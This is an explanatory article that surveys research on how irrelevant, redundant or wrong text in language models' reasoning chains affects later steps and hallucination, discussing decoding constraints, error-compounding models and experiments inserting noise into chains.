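# Long and noisy reasoning chains in language models: their effect on hallucination and reasoning errors, and decoding constraints as a remedy

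## How a model writes a reasoning chain, and the argument for keeping it short

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Since 2024, developers have released many models that write out their working, often thousands of words of it, before answering. These models do much better than their predecessors at mathematics, programming and science questions. But their working also contains a lot of repetition, second-guessing and stray remarks, and a growing number of researchers argue that this excess makes wrong answers and invented facts more likely. One remedy is to change the procedure that picks each next word so that the model never writes the excess.

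### How a model picks the next word

Language models handle text as tokens. A token may be a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, put the usual size of that vocabulary at tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and add up to nothing in particular, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

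$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Whoever runs the model can set the temperature $T$, which is a positive number. Because the sum includes every logit, lowering one logit makes all the other tokens more likely.

Hydari and Iqbal work the formula through for a toy vocabulary of four tokens. Theirs are the possible moves of a customer-service program, but the same numbers could belong to four words that might open the next sentence of a piece of arithmetic:

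| Candidate | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| "Wait" | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| "Next" | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| "Perhaps" | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Decoding is the procedure that turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding, the simplest version, always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line of length one, cut into pieces whose lengths are the tokens' probabilities. Temperature resizes the pieces before the throw. Truncation removes the smallest pieces and stretches the rest to fill the line. Top-k truncation keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities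 add up to a chosen threshold. *DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) reports that the recommended settings for Qwen3, a family of models used in much of this research, are a temperature of 0.6, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95.

Whichever token comes out, the program appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage $w_1, \dots, w_n$ after a question $x$ is therefore a product in which every factor depends on everything before it:

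$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

In this formula, the model's own earlier sentences are to the right of the bar with the question, and they influence the next token just as the question does. Ordinary decoding can't erase text, so even if the model writes that its last line was mistaken, that line stays in the input for every later token.

### Reasoning chains and reasoning models

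A reasoning chain, also called a chain of thought, trace or rationale, is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. Researchers usually divide it into steps, but they don't all use the same method. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes studies that split chains by sentence, at blank lines, or wherever another language model places a boundary, so step counts from different studies may not be comparable.

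At first, people had to ask a model to write out its steps. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (2026) traces the practice to 2022, when Wei and colleagues showed that including a template for the reasoning in the prompt could dramatically improve a model's answers. Developers then began training models to write chains without being asked, and these are called reasoning models. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant recipe as having two stages. The model first learns to imitate worked examples, then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries many problems and receives a reward when a checker confirms the final answer. Other reasoning models learn to imitate the output of an existing one.

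*When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's output as a reasoning phase, enclosed between two special markers, followed by a solution phase that sums up the reasoning and gives the answer. In the reasoning phase, the model breaks the problem into parts, tries approaches, checks results and corrects itself. It often begins a recheck or a change of approach with a transition word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively".

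The simplest explanation for why written reasoning helps follows from the product formula. Once a model has written down an intermediate result, that result is part of the input, and later tokens can build on it. Each written token also gives the model more computation. Written steps also give the model something to check before it commits to an answer, a benefit that *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) lists alongside better scores in arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic tasks. *Hint Tuning* (2026) describes a general pattern in which accuracy rises with the computation a model spends on answering, whether on one longer chain or on several chains whose answers it pools. Any argument for short chains has to account for these benefits.

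According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the dispute over whether the chains amount to reasoning is far from settled. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the narrower point that a displayed chain is generated text and need not record the computation behind the answer. The argument for short chains doesn't depend on settling this, because a sentence in the chain is input to every later token whether or not it records how the model reached its answer.

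### False facts and bad steps

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact although neither its input nor the world supports it. A reasoning error is an invalid or miscalculated step, and it can occur even when every stated fact is true. Lee and Hockenmaier illustrate the difference with Albert Einstein, who was born in 1879 and died in 1955 at the age of 76. With a small change their example yields two chains:

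- *Einstein was born in 1889. He lived to be 76. So he died in 1965.* The birth year is false, and the addition is correct. This chain contains a hallucination.
- *Einstein was born in 1879. He lived to be 76. So he died in 1965.* Both facts are true, and the sum should come to 1955. This chain contains a reasoning error.

Both chains end in the same false sentence, so the fault can't be identified from the answer alone, only from where it entered the chain. Yu and colleagues record unsupported premises and invalid inferences separately, and note that one failure may call for retrieving evidence and another for correcting a step. If a model never learned Einstein's birth year, further reasoning will not produce it, as *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* stresses. A shorter chain will not produce it either, though it may leave the model less room to invent one.

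Papers do not consistently distinguish hallucinations from reasoning errors, which makes their claims hard to compare. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) counts as a hallucination a solution that correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3. Under the definitions above, this is only a reasoning error. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "logic-based hallucination" for a similar case, in which the content may be true but the inference from it is bad. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses "reasoning hallucination" for nearly the reverse, a well-constructed chain that contains false facts. So when a paper reports fewer hallucinations, it may have counted false facts, bad steps or both.

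### What a decoding constraint is

A decoding constraint is a rule that forbids, penalises or cuts off some continuations while the model is writing. It does not change the model's weights (the numbers set in training).

Forbidding a token is the easiest rule to write down. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a mask. At each position, the rule sets the probability of every token outside a permitted set to zero, then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one again. If a rule forbids "Wait" in the table above, at temperature 1, its 20 per cent is shared among the other three words in proportion to their probabilities, and "So" rises from 0.637 to 0.798. A rule can instead penalise a token. Subtracting 2 from the logit of "Wait" lowers its probability to about 3 per cent, so the model can still write it where its logit is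 high enough. A rule can also end the chain by inserting the marker that closes the reasoning phase, after which the model has to answer from the reasoning it has written so far.

Prompting and training can also shorten chains, but both act before the model computes the logits that go into the softmax formula. A prompt that asks for brevity changes the text from which the model computes its logits, and training for brevity changes the model's weights. A decoding constraint lets the model compute its logits as usual and intervenes afterwards. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also separates decoding from prompt engineering and training.

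Prompting for a short chain takes almost no effort, but Luo and Chen point out that its effect depends on how closely the model follows the instruction. *S3-CoT* (2026) distinguishes two families of training methods: fine-tuning on short chains, and training with a reward that weighs accuracy against length. Both have to be repeated for every new model. A decoding constraint needs no training and does not depend on the model following an instruction, but it does need a rule for telling, in the middle of a chain, which continuations the answer can do without.

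### The argument

Call text in a chain noise if it does not help to reach the right answer, whether because it is irrelevant, redundant or wrong. The case for constraining decoding then has four premises:

1. Reasoning chains contain text that the answer does not need.
2. Such text makes later text more likely to be wrong.
3. Longer chains contain more of it and therefore err more.
4. A rule applied during decoding can remove it without removing steps the answer needs.

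If all four claims are true, constraining decoding reduces reasoning errors and hallucinations. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) makes nearly the whole argument, saying that redundant steps sometimes mislead reasoning models and that suitable limits on reasoning improve accuracy. Much of the research on short chains aims only for faster answers that use less compute. Those savings are possible if chains contain needless text and a rule can safely remove it, even if the text does no harm. Improving accuracy also requires the claims about harm and about length.

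The least disputed part of the argument is that chains contain needless text. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* describes unnecessary inference steps as routine. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) offers a way to measure them in chains that led to a right answer. It defines a chain's redundancy as the largest share of steps that can be cut from the end with the model still answering correctly when made to answer at once. This measure misses needless text in the middle of a chain, and it does not apply to chains that ended in a wrong answer. The claim that chains contain needless text would be false if removing even small parts of ordinary chains regularly turned right answers into wrong ones.

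The claim that noisy text does harm depends on each token influencing the ones after it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) hypothesizes that training teaches models to continue a text consistently, so a model that has written something false tends to write more that agrees with it. This seems to explain the harm from false text well, but it is a much weaker explanation for a true sentence repeated three times, which gives the model nothing false to agree with. The claim that redundant or irrelevant text does harm therefore needs separate evidence. It would be wrong if models answered just as accurately with such noise inserted into their chains as without it.

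Hard questions tend to produce both long reasoning chains and wrong answers, so the two could be correlated even if length did no harm. *MM-THEBench* (2026), which tests models that take images as well as text, relies on a correlation to conclude that longer chains amplify hallucinations in reasoning. The argument for short chains needs a comparison between long and short chains from the same model on the same question, and it would fail if the long ones went wrong no more often.

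The remaining problem is how to remove text safely. Luo and Chen observe that the first check of an answer can catch an error, while repeating the same check adds tokens but no information. Both checks may begin with "Wait". A rule applied during decoding can use only the text generated so far, which is not enough to determine whether the answer in it is right.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with the prompt and the chain held fixed, a mask on the final answer cannot make the right answer less likely if it never excludes that answer, because rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one cannot lower any of them. This guarantee does not extend to rules that constrain the chain. Accuracy falls to zero if a rule excludes every chain that leads to the right answer, and the model is always right if the rule allows only those chains. Practical rules keep some good chains and some bad ones,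 so they could raise or lower accuracy. The premise would be refuted if every rule strict enough to remove the noise also removed steps that right answers depend on.

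## What irrelevant, redundant or wrong text does to the reasoning after it

A sum in base 9 can show all three kinds of noise. Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8 and carries nines where ordinary arithmetic carries tens. To add 86 and 57, a model adds 6 and 7 and gets thirteen, which is one nine and four, so it writes 4 and carries 1. Then 8, 5 and the carried 1 make fourteen, or one nine and five, and the answer is 154. Along the way the chain might also contain:

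- *There are five oceans on Earth.* This is true and irrelevant.
- *Thirteen is one nine and four, so the digit is 4*, for the third time. This is true and redundant.
- *In base 9, 5 + 5 = 10.* This is wrong, because ten is one nine and one, which base 9 writes as 11.

In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) give the remark about oceans and the incorrect sum as examples of noise, and distinguish two places where noise can enter a prompt. It can be in the question, such as a remark in a base-9 problem that 3 + 7 = 10 in base 10, or in a worked example, a solved problem placed before the question to show the model how to proceed. The argument for short chains concerns noise in a third place, the chain the model itself is writing.

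### How much of a chain is noise

Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Denoiser*, labelled the steps in the reasoning chains that Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, wrote for the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition. They split the chains into 4,355 steps, starting a new one at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm" and at some paragraph breaks. They judged 27.1 per cent of the steps informative, 24.1 per cent irrelevant and 48.8 per cent repetitive. Three graduate students checked a random sample of the labels and mostly agreed with one another.

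By this count almost three quarters of the steps are noise, but the labels depend on hindsight. A step counts as repetitive if its content reappears later in a more complete or decisive form. The first derivation of a result can therefore be labelled repetitive because the model restated it afterwards, even though that step was new at the time and the restatement may have depended on it. "Irrelevant" is also broader here than in the oceans example. It covers any step without useful information about the problem, so "Hmm, let me think" would qualify.

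Fang and colleagues then trained a filter to remove noisy steps and had Qwen3-8B answer again from what remained. With about 70 per cent of each chain removed, accuracy on a mixed set of mathematics problems was 80.00 per cent, compared with 81.43 per cent with the full chains. If this was their usual test set of 140 problems, the difference is two problems. The model therefore hardly needed the deleted text to answer. Accuracy did not rise, but the noise may still have done harm, because the model had written the surviving steps with the noise in its input, and deleting it afterwards could not undo any influence it had on them.

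The filter was meant to help programs that detect hallucinated answers. One detector, which reads the model's internal state, rated a wrong answer as more likely to be hallucinated than a right one about 81 per cent of the time with full mathematics chains and 87 per cent with filtered ones. This is evidence that noise makes hallucinations harder to detect, but it doesn't show whether noise causes them.

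A second measure gives a similar proportion. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) took correct chains from five reasoning models, on mathematics problems that the models usually got wrong without a chain. They removed any step that gave the answer away and everything after the point where the chain was already sufficient. They then tried deleting the remaining steps one by one, keeping a deletion only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five tries and the shortened text was still something the model was fairly likely to write. Between 18 and 31 per cent of the steps remained, depending on the model and the problem set.

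That figure comes from deleting steps in order of their measured influence on later ones. Deleting them in random order left 22 to 33 per cent, which is hardly more. Many different selections of steps are therefore enough to reach the right answer. A step left out of one selection may be essential to another, so a removable step is not necessarily noise.

Both studies support the claim that chains contain text the answer does not need. But Nikankin and colleagues also found that needless steps are hard to recognise from their wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model than the one that wrote the chains, classified steps as removable or important from the text with at most 60 per cent accuracy. A small classifier that used the writing model's internal activations reached 80 per cent or more. A decoding constraint that uses only the text has no better information than Gemini had.

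### Noise in worked examples

Zhou and colleagues built NoRa, a dataset of 26,391 questions, to measure how noise in worked examples affects a model's reasoning. Most of their tests used a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which was not a reasoning model. Each prompt contained three worked examples with correct answers, and they added noise only to the reasoning chains between question and answer. For base-9 addition, they added two, four or six noisy thoughts to a chain of eight sound ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with results for the noisy conditions averaged over these three levels.

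| Task | No examples | Clean examples | Irrelevant thoughts | Wrong thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 7.2 | 46.4 | 32.1 | 13.1 |
| Turning commands into symbols | 8.8 | 32.7 | 25.4 | 26.0 |
| Family relations | 40.0 | 45.7 | 42.7 | 32.8 |

Irrelevant thoughts lowered accuracy by 14 points in base-9 addition but by only 3 on family relations (questions such as who an aunt's sister's mother is). This may be because GPT-3.5 relied more on the examples for addition. Without them, it could barely add in base 9 but could already answer many of the family questions. On all three tasks, irrelevant thoughts removed roughly a third to a half of the accuracy gained from clean examples. Wrong thoughts could remove more than the whole gain. With six in each example, base-9 accuracy fell to 6.0 per cent, below the score with no examples.

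Zhou and colleagues also found that lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0 raised base-9 accuracy from 46.4 to 61.0 per cent with clean examples, but left it at 5.0 per cent when the examples contained the most wrong thoughts.

These losses are large, but they are weak evidence of how faulty text in a model's own chain affects its later reasoning. A worked example shows the model how to reason, so GPT-3.5 may have copied the faults as part of the method. A stray sentence in the model's own chain isn't presented as an example to follow. Unlike GPT-3.5, reasoning models also learned during training to recheck and abandon what they have written.

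### Noise in the model's own chain

The largest test of noise in a model's own chain is *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* by von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026). They began with 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic that all nine of their open reasoning models had solved. The models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. For each problem, they cut the model's chain after about 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of its length, discarded the rest, altered the chain in one of seven ways and had the same model continue it eight times. They counted a model as having recovered if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

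Most models almost always recovered from changes to their reasoning, whatever the type of change. Changes early in the chain did more damage, and the smallest model was by far the worst at recovering. When a wrong step was inserted 30 per cent of the way through the reasoning on a logic problem, that model answered correctly 63 per cent of the time, while the other eight did so between 94 and 99.8 per cent of the time. The models often explicitly rejected the noise as they continued. After a Wikipedia passage about slavery interrupted a problem on two-digit numbers, one model wrote that its problem was about something else and that it should refocus.

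A model can reach the right answer without repairing its chain. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that often answer correctly even though an inserted error has corrupted the written reasoning. In those cases the error hardly matters to someone who only wants the answer, but it would still mislead a reader who relies on the chain.

The models also wrote extra text to recover. The next table shows how much longer or shorter their chains became, not counting the inserted text. The middle column is the median of the nine models.

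| What went into the chain | Median change in length | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| One correct step by another model | +6% | 0% to +404% |
| A paraphrase of the whole chain so far | −37% | −62% to +331% |
| Random characters in the latest step | +18% | +6% to +502% |
| A Wikipedia paragraph | +158% | +53% to +665% |
| A wrong step | +16% | +9% to +390% |
| A false mathematical fact | +20% | +11% to +392% |
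| The first sentence of a chain on another topic | +35% | +21% to +441% |

The Wikipedia paragraph was true but irrelevant to the problem, and it lengthened chains far more than a false fact did. The model had to redo the step that the paragraph replaced, but one lost step can't account for increases this large. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote more than four times as much after every alteration, even when the inserted text was a correct step, so the interruption itself seems to have lengthened its chains. For the other models, irrelevant text mostly led to more reasoning and seldom to a wrong answer. A long, noisy chain may therefore be long because of the noise, which makes it harder to attribute errors to length.

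Von Recum and colleagues also inserted up to five wrong steps into a model's reasoning, letting the model write a paragraph of its own between them. Accuracy on the logic problems fell from 99.8 to 99.1 per cent for QwQ-32B, one of the strongest models, from 94.2 to 84.9 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 63.4 to 45.6 per cent for the smallest. Errors can therefore add up in weaker models. The inserted errors came from another model, however, so the evidence on self-conditioning, in which a model's own earlier mistakes lead to more, needs separate treatment.

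QwQ-32B recovered in 97.1 per cent of cases when it continued altered chains that the smallest model had begun. The smallest model recovered in only 67.1 per cent of cases when it continued altered chains from QwQ-32B, about as often as with its own chains. Recovery appears to depend much more on the ability of the model that continues than on the quality of the chain it is given.

### Doubt as a means of recovery

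Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other alteration, although it was supposed to be harmless. Another model had reworded the chain, with instructions to keep all the information. Von Recum and colleagues used a classifier to find sentences that cast doubt on the preceding reasoning, which made up 15.3 per cent of ordinary chains. After noise, the rate jumped, then returned to normal within about five sentences. In paraphrased text it was only 6.8 per cent, and it stayed low, at 7.6 per cent, when the original model resumed, as though the model had adopted the more assured style. After the paraphrase, seven of the nine models wrote shorter chains.

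Their explanation is that models recover by expressing doubt, and that a chain without doubts leads to fewer checks. This is plausible, but the paraphrase is hard to compare with the other alterations because it changed everything up to the cut, while they changed or added a single step. A judge model also rated 7 per cent of the paraphrased mathematics chains and 8 per cent of the logic chains as no longer equivalent to the originals, so lost content may explain part of the drop. The drop was also modest, and most models still scored high.

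A more direct test added the word "Wait" after the alteration. On the logic problems, this raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points when a sentence from an unrelated chain appeared early in the reasoning, and by about 7 points when it appeared late. For most other alterations the gain was under 3 points. After a wrong step it was less than 1 point, probably because most models already recovered from wrong steps without the added word. QwQ-32B gained almost nothing from adding "Wait".

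All this counts against the claim that a rule can remove noise safely. A reader of a finished chain could fairly label many of its doubts as noise, but a decoding constraint that masks transition words would also remove the doubts that begin a correction.

### Why other experiments find less recovery

The high recovery rates may not hold for harder problems. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model, even one with 1.5 billion weights, had solved, so a wrong answer after an alteration is probably due to the alteration. But such problems are easy for a 32-billion-weight model, which can start again from the question if the alteration spoils its reasoning, whereas a restart might fail on a problem at the limit of its ability.

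Results in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) suggest that the objection has some force. Li and Goyal interrupted the chains of fifteen open models with reasoning that the same model had written for a different question. On mathematics problems that all fifteen had solved in all eight tries, the models recovered 74.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 59.1 per cent in coding. When Li and Goyal instead tested each model on problems it had solved itself, which the other models might find hard, all fifteen did worse in mathematics. QwQ-32B, for example, fell from 79.7 to 62.6 per cent. Part of that fall could be ordinary inconsistency, because this second set could include problems that the model had not solved in all eight tries.

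The choice of problems can't be the whole explanation, though. QwQ-32B recovered nearly always in von Recum and colleagues' experiments, but only in four cases out of five on Li and Goyal's easy set. An important difference is the amount of foreign text. Von Recum and colleagues inserted one sentence from an unrelated chain, whereas Li and Goyal by default inserted a fifth of a chain, which often contained substantial coherent work on an unrelated problem.

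Recovery was worse still in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* by Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), who put the noise at the very start of the chain. They used four kinds of text:

- filler with no content, such as a promise to work through the problem step by step;
- reasoning about an unrelated question, for instance photosynthesis in place of algebra;
- reasoning about a slightly different question, such as the value of a polynomial at 6 when the task asks for its value at 8;
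- reasoning about the right question that ends in a wrong answer.

This test mainly used five versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, with 7 to 70 billion weights. Accuracy fell with every kind of text, by up to 92 per cent of its original value. Yet when Yang and colleagues asked the models whether the same passages were helpful, the larger models identified the irrelevant ones almost perfectly. Evidently, a model that could recognise noise when asked did not always abandon it in the middle of a chain.

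To see how this happens, they examined 30 failures of the 70-billion-weight model after it had received only the first tenth of an irrelevant chain. In 28, the model continued with the irrelevant problem. In 29, it stopped at least once to re-examine its work, but it checked the steps within that problem and never identified that it was solving the wrong one. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points after wrong reasoning or a full chain on an altered question, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level.

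Von Recum and colleagues consider this set-up less realistic than theirs, because the chain contains none of the model's own work on the question. The model can return only to the question. The full-length passages could also end with a finished answer, so a model that treated them as correct could stop there. Because these conditions are severe, the results are better evidence of what noise can do than of its usual effect.

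The two studies also seem to disagree about whether larger models are more robust. Von Recum and colleagues found that they generally were, while Yang and colleagues found that the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest after a short irrelevant opening. Li and Goyal found little correlation between recovery and general ability. AM-Thinking-32B, the best at mathematics of the models they tested, recovered 33.4 per cent of the time, while the far smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4 per cent of the time. Training seems to explain part of this difference, since models trained on the reasoning chains of a teacher that recovered poorly also recovered poorly, even when all the chains were correct.

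How well the noise fits its surroundings probably also matters. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), the standard inserted step is a statement about the Amazon rainforest. When the researchers instead inserted a step that concerned the problem but did not follow from anything before it, the models' accuracy at detecting the change fell below chance. Unrelated text, such as Wikipedia paragraphs or statements about oceans, may therefore be the easiest noise to reject. A model's own mistakes are usually about the problem and in its own style, and they can occur early, when there is little sound reasoning to build on. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that short, flawed beginnings lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on selected AIME problems by almost 20 points.

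*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines errors that models made without anything being inserted into their reasoning. It classifies 89 per cent of 484 errors by four models as traps, in which an early wrong turn shapes everything after it and the model never corrects it. This contrasts with the near-perfect recovery from inserted mistakes. However, the sample excludes chains in which the model took a wrong turn and then corrected it, so the figure doesn't measure how often early mistakes go uncorrected.

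The evidence of harm is thus strongest for wrong reasoning and long digressions, especially at the start of a chain. Most of the noise that Fang and colleagues found in natural chains is of other kinds, and repetition alone makes up almost half of all steps. The closest match in these experiments is the filler that Yang and colleagues assembled from phrases the models commonly use. It also lowered accuracy, but less than the most damaging kinds of text. None of these experiments repeated a settled step while leaving the rest of the chain unchanged, so they do not test whether redundancy alone makes later reasoning worse.

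## How a mistake affects the steps that follow

In most of the experiments so far, a researcher or another model wrote the mistakes and inserted them. In ordinary use, a model makes its own mistakes, and a longer chain gives it more chances to make them, which is the simplest argument against long chains.

### Compounding without repair

Suppose that each step is right with probability $p$, whatever came before it, and that the model never repairs a mistake. A chain of $n$ steps is then right only if every step is right, which has probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.98$, the probability that the whole chain is right is 82 per cent for 10 steps and 36 per cent for 50.

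Yann LeCun used this argument in a 2023 debate to claim that models which write one token at a time are doomed. By this argument, an error rate of 1 per cent per token gives a text of 100 tokens a 37 per cent chance of containing no error. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) also credits Dziri and colleagues with a more formal proof. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula, that a small gain in accuracy per step allows a much longer chain. With an accuracy of $p$ per step, the chance of success falls to one half after about $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ steps, which is 35 steps for $p = 0.98$, 69 for 0.99 and 693 for 0.999.

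Some evidence supports the formula. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) examined agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many actions. Their success declined roughly as if they had a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks that take people 59 minutes. The formula then predicts 80 per cent success on 19-minute tasks, and the model's measured success reached that rate on 15-minute tasks. Ord takes the fit as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from their mistakes.

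A more direct test, in *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), went against the assumption that each step fails independently. In that test, gpt-5.5 passed 94.9 per cent of short programming segments taken singly. If failures were independent, it would have completed about 35 per cent of chains of 20 segments, but it completed 72.7 per cent. Part of the gap comes from the way the benchmark grades chains, but the failures also weren't independent. A model that could handle the early segments of a task could usually handle the later ones, so failures were concentrated in some runs and more of the other runs had none.

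Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that most tokens are very unlikely to be wrong, because grammar and the preceding text almost determine them. They estimate that only 5 to 10 per cent of tokens are decisive. If it is 9 per cent, the text of 100 tokens has a 91 per cent chance of being right. The chance still declines with length, though more slowly, and is down to 40 per cent at 1,000 tokens. The decline would stop only if the number of decisive tokens grew more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues assume but have not measured. If they are right, redundant sentences are fairly safe, since repeating a settled result adds few decisive tokens.

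Their other objection is that models correct themselves partway through a text. The formula rules this out, and some recent theory still does. For example, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

### Compounding with repair

Repair is easy to add. Let $a$ be the chance that a step takes a correct chain into error, and $b$ the chance that a step brings a wrong chain back. The chain is correct after step $n$ if it was correct before and stayed so, or if it was wrong and the model repaired it:

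$$P_n = (1-a)\,P_{n-1} + b\,(1-P_{n-1})$$

For a chain that starts correct, the solution is

$$P_n = s + (1-s)(1-a-b)^n, \qquad s = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

Here $s$ is the accuracy at which new errors and repairs balance, and accuracy levels off there as the chain grows. Without repair, $s$ is zero and the formula reduces to $(1-a)^n$. In the table, the error rate is fixed at 2 per cent per step and only the chance of repair varies.

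| Chance of repair per step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 0.03 | 84% | 63% | 60% |
| 0.18 | 91% | 90% | 90% |

Cutting a chain from 50 steps to 10 raises accuracy by 45 percentage points if the model never repairs a mistake, by 21 points in the middle row and by only 1 point in the last row. A rule that shortens chains can also lower accuracy. Suppose it halves a 50-step chain by suppressing every recheck, so that the chance of repair drops from 0.03 to zero. Accuracy then falls from 63 to 60 per cent.

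The same reasoning applies to a chain that may already be wrong. Further steps help on average when the model's current result is less likely to be right than $s$, and hurt when it is more likely.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this formula for a model that receives its last answer and tries the question again. They estimated $a$ and $b$ from one round, and the resulting curves closely matched the accuracy measured over five rounds. But their models received only the latest answer, so old mistakes could not accumulate in the input as they do in a chain. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, applied the idea to the steps of a chain. They trained a scoring model to estimate both chances separately for every step, and it guided the search for good solutions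 better than scorers built on the assumption that a chain cannot recover from its first error.

How often models repair mistakes depends heavily on the setting. On easy problems, models recover almost completely from inserted mistakes, which implies that they are likely to repair a mistake or at least get round it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models corrected an inserted error in 27 per cent of cases, reached the right answer without correcting it in 45 per cent and ended with a wrong answer in 28 per cent. Agents seem to do worse. *SecondChance* (2026) includes 57 errors known to be fixable. On two of its benchmarks, the best model completed 54 per cent of the repairs when it had a plan, and nine of twelve models repaired nothing without one.

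Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that no response removed the error in any of them. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents repair errors, but it shows that having the evidence in the input does not guarantee that agents will correct an error.

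The formula treats $a$ and $b$ as constants, but they may not be. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1 per cent after a correct step and 8.9 per cent after a wrong one. A model that keeps making new errors after a mistake is less likely to recover. The higher rate doesn't affect the chance of completing a chain without any mistake, which depends only on error rates while every earlier step is correct. The two rates do not prove that one error causes the next, because a hard stretch of a problem could also produce several errors in a row.

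### Snowballing

The first well-known evidence that one mistake can cause others came from models that answered before they reasoned. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions. Some asked whether a number was prime, others whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given university, or whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models began with Yes or No more than 95 per cent of the time, were usually wrong, and then justified the wrong answer. GPT-4 wrote that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When asked in a new session, GPT-4 said that 13 was not a factor of 9677.

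ChatGPT rejected 67 per cent of its own false claims in this way, and GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent, so lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain most of them. The researchers concluded that the models had produced these claims to match their opening Yes or No. But every claim in these checks was false, so a model inclined to answer No would appear to recognise its mistakes.

Writing more before the answer greatly reduced errors, which weakens the case for short chains. When told to think step by step, the models made no errors on senators and had error rates of at most 10 per cent on primes and 30 per cent on flights. But mistakes could also snowball within the chain. In one example, ChatGPT stated that three flights left a city when there were only two, and then named a third that did not exist. The miscount was a reasoning error that led to a hallucination. About 95 per cent of the answers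 that GPT-4 still got wrong contained snowballed claims.

### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues tested the causal link with a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn gives the model a word, and it must look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct totals are 88 and 57.

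Seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, had to give the total without any written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost without error when they did only one of these, so the mistakes came from doing both while keeping a total.

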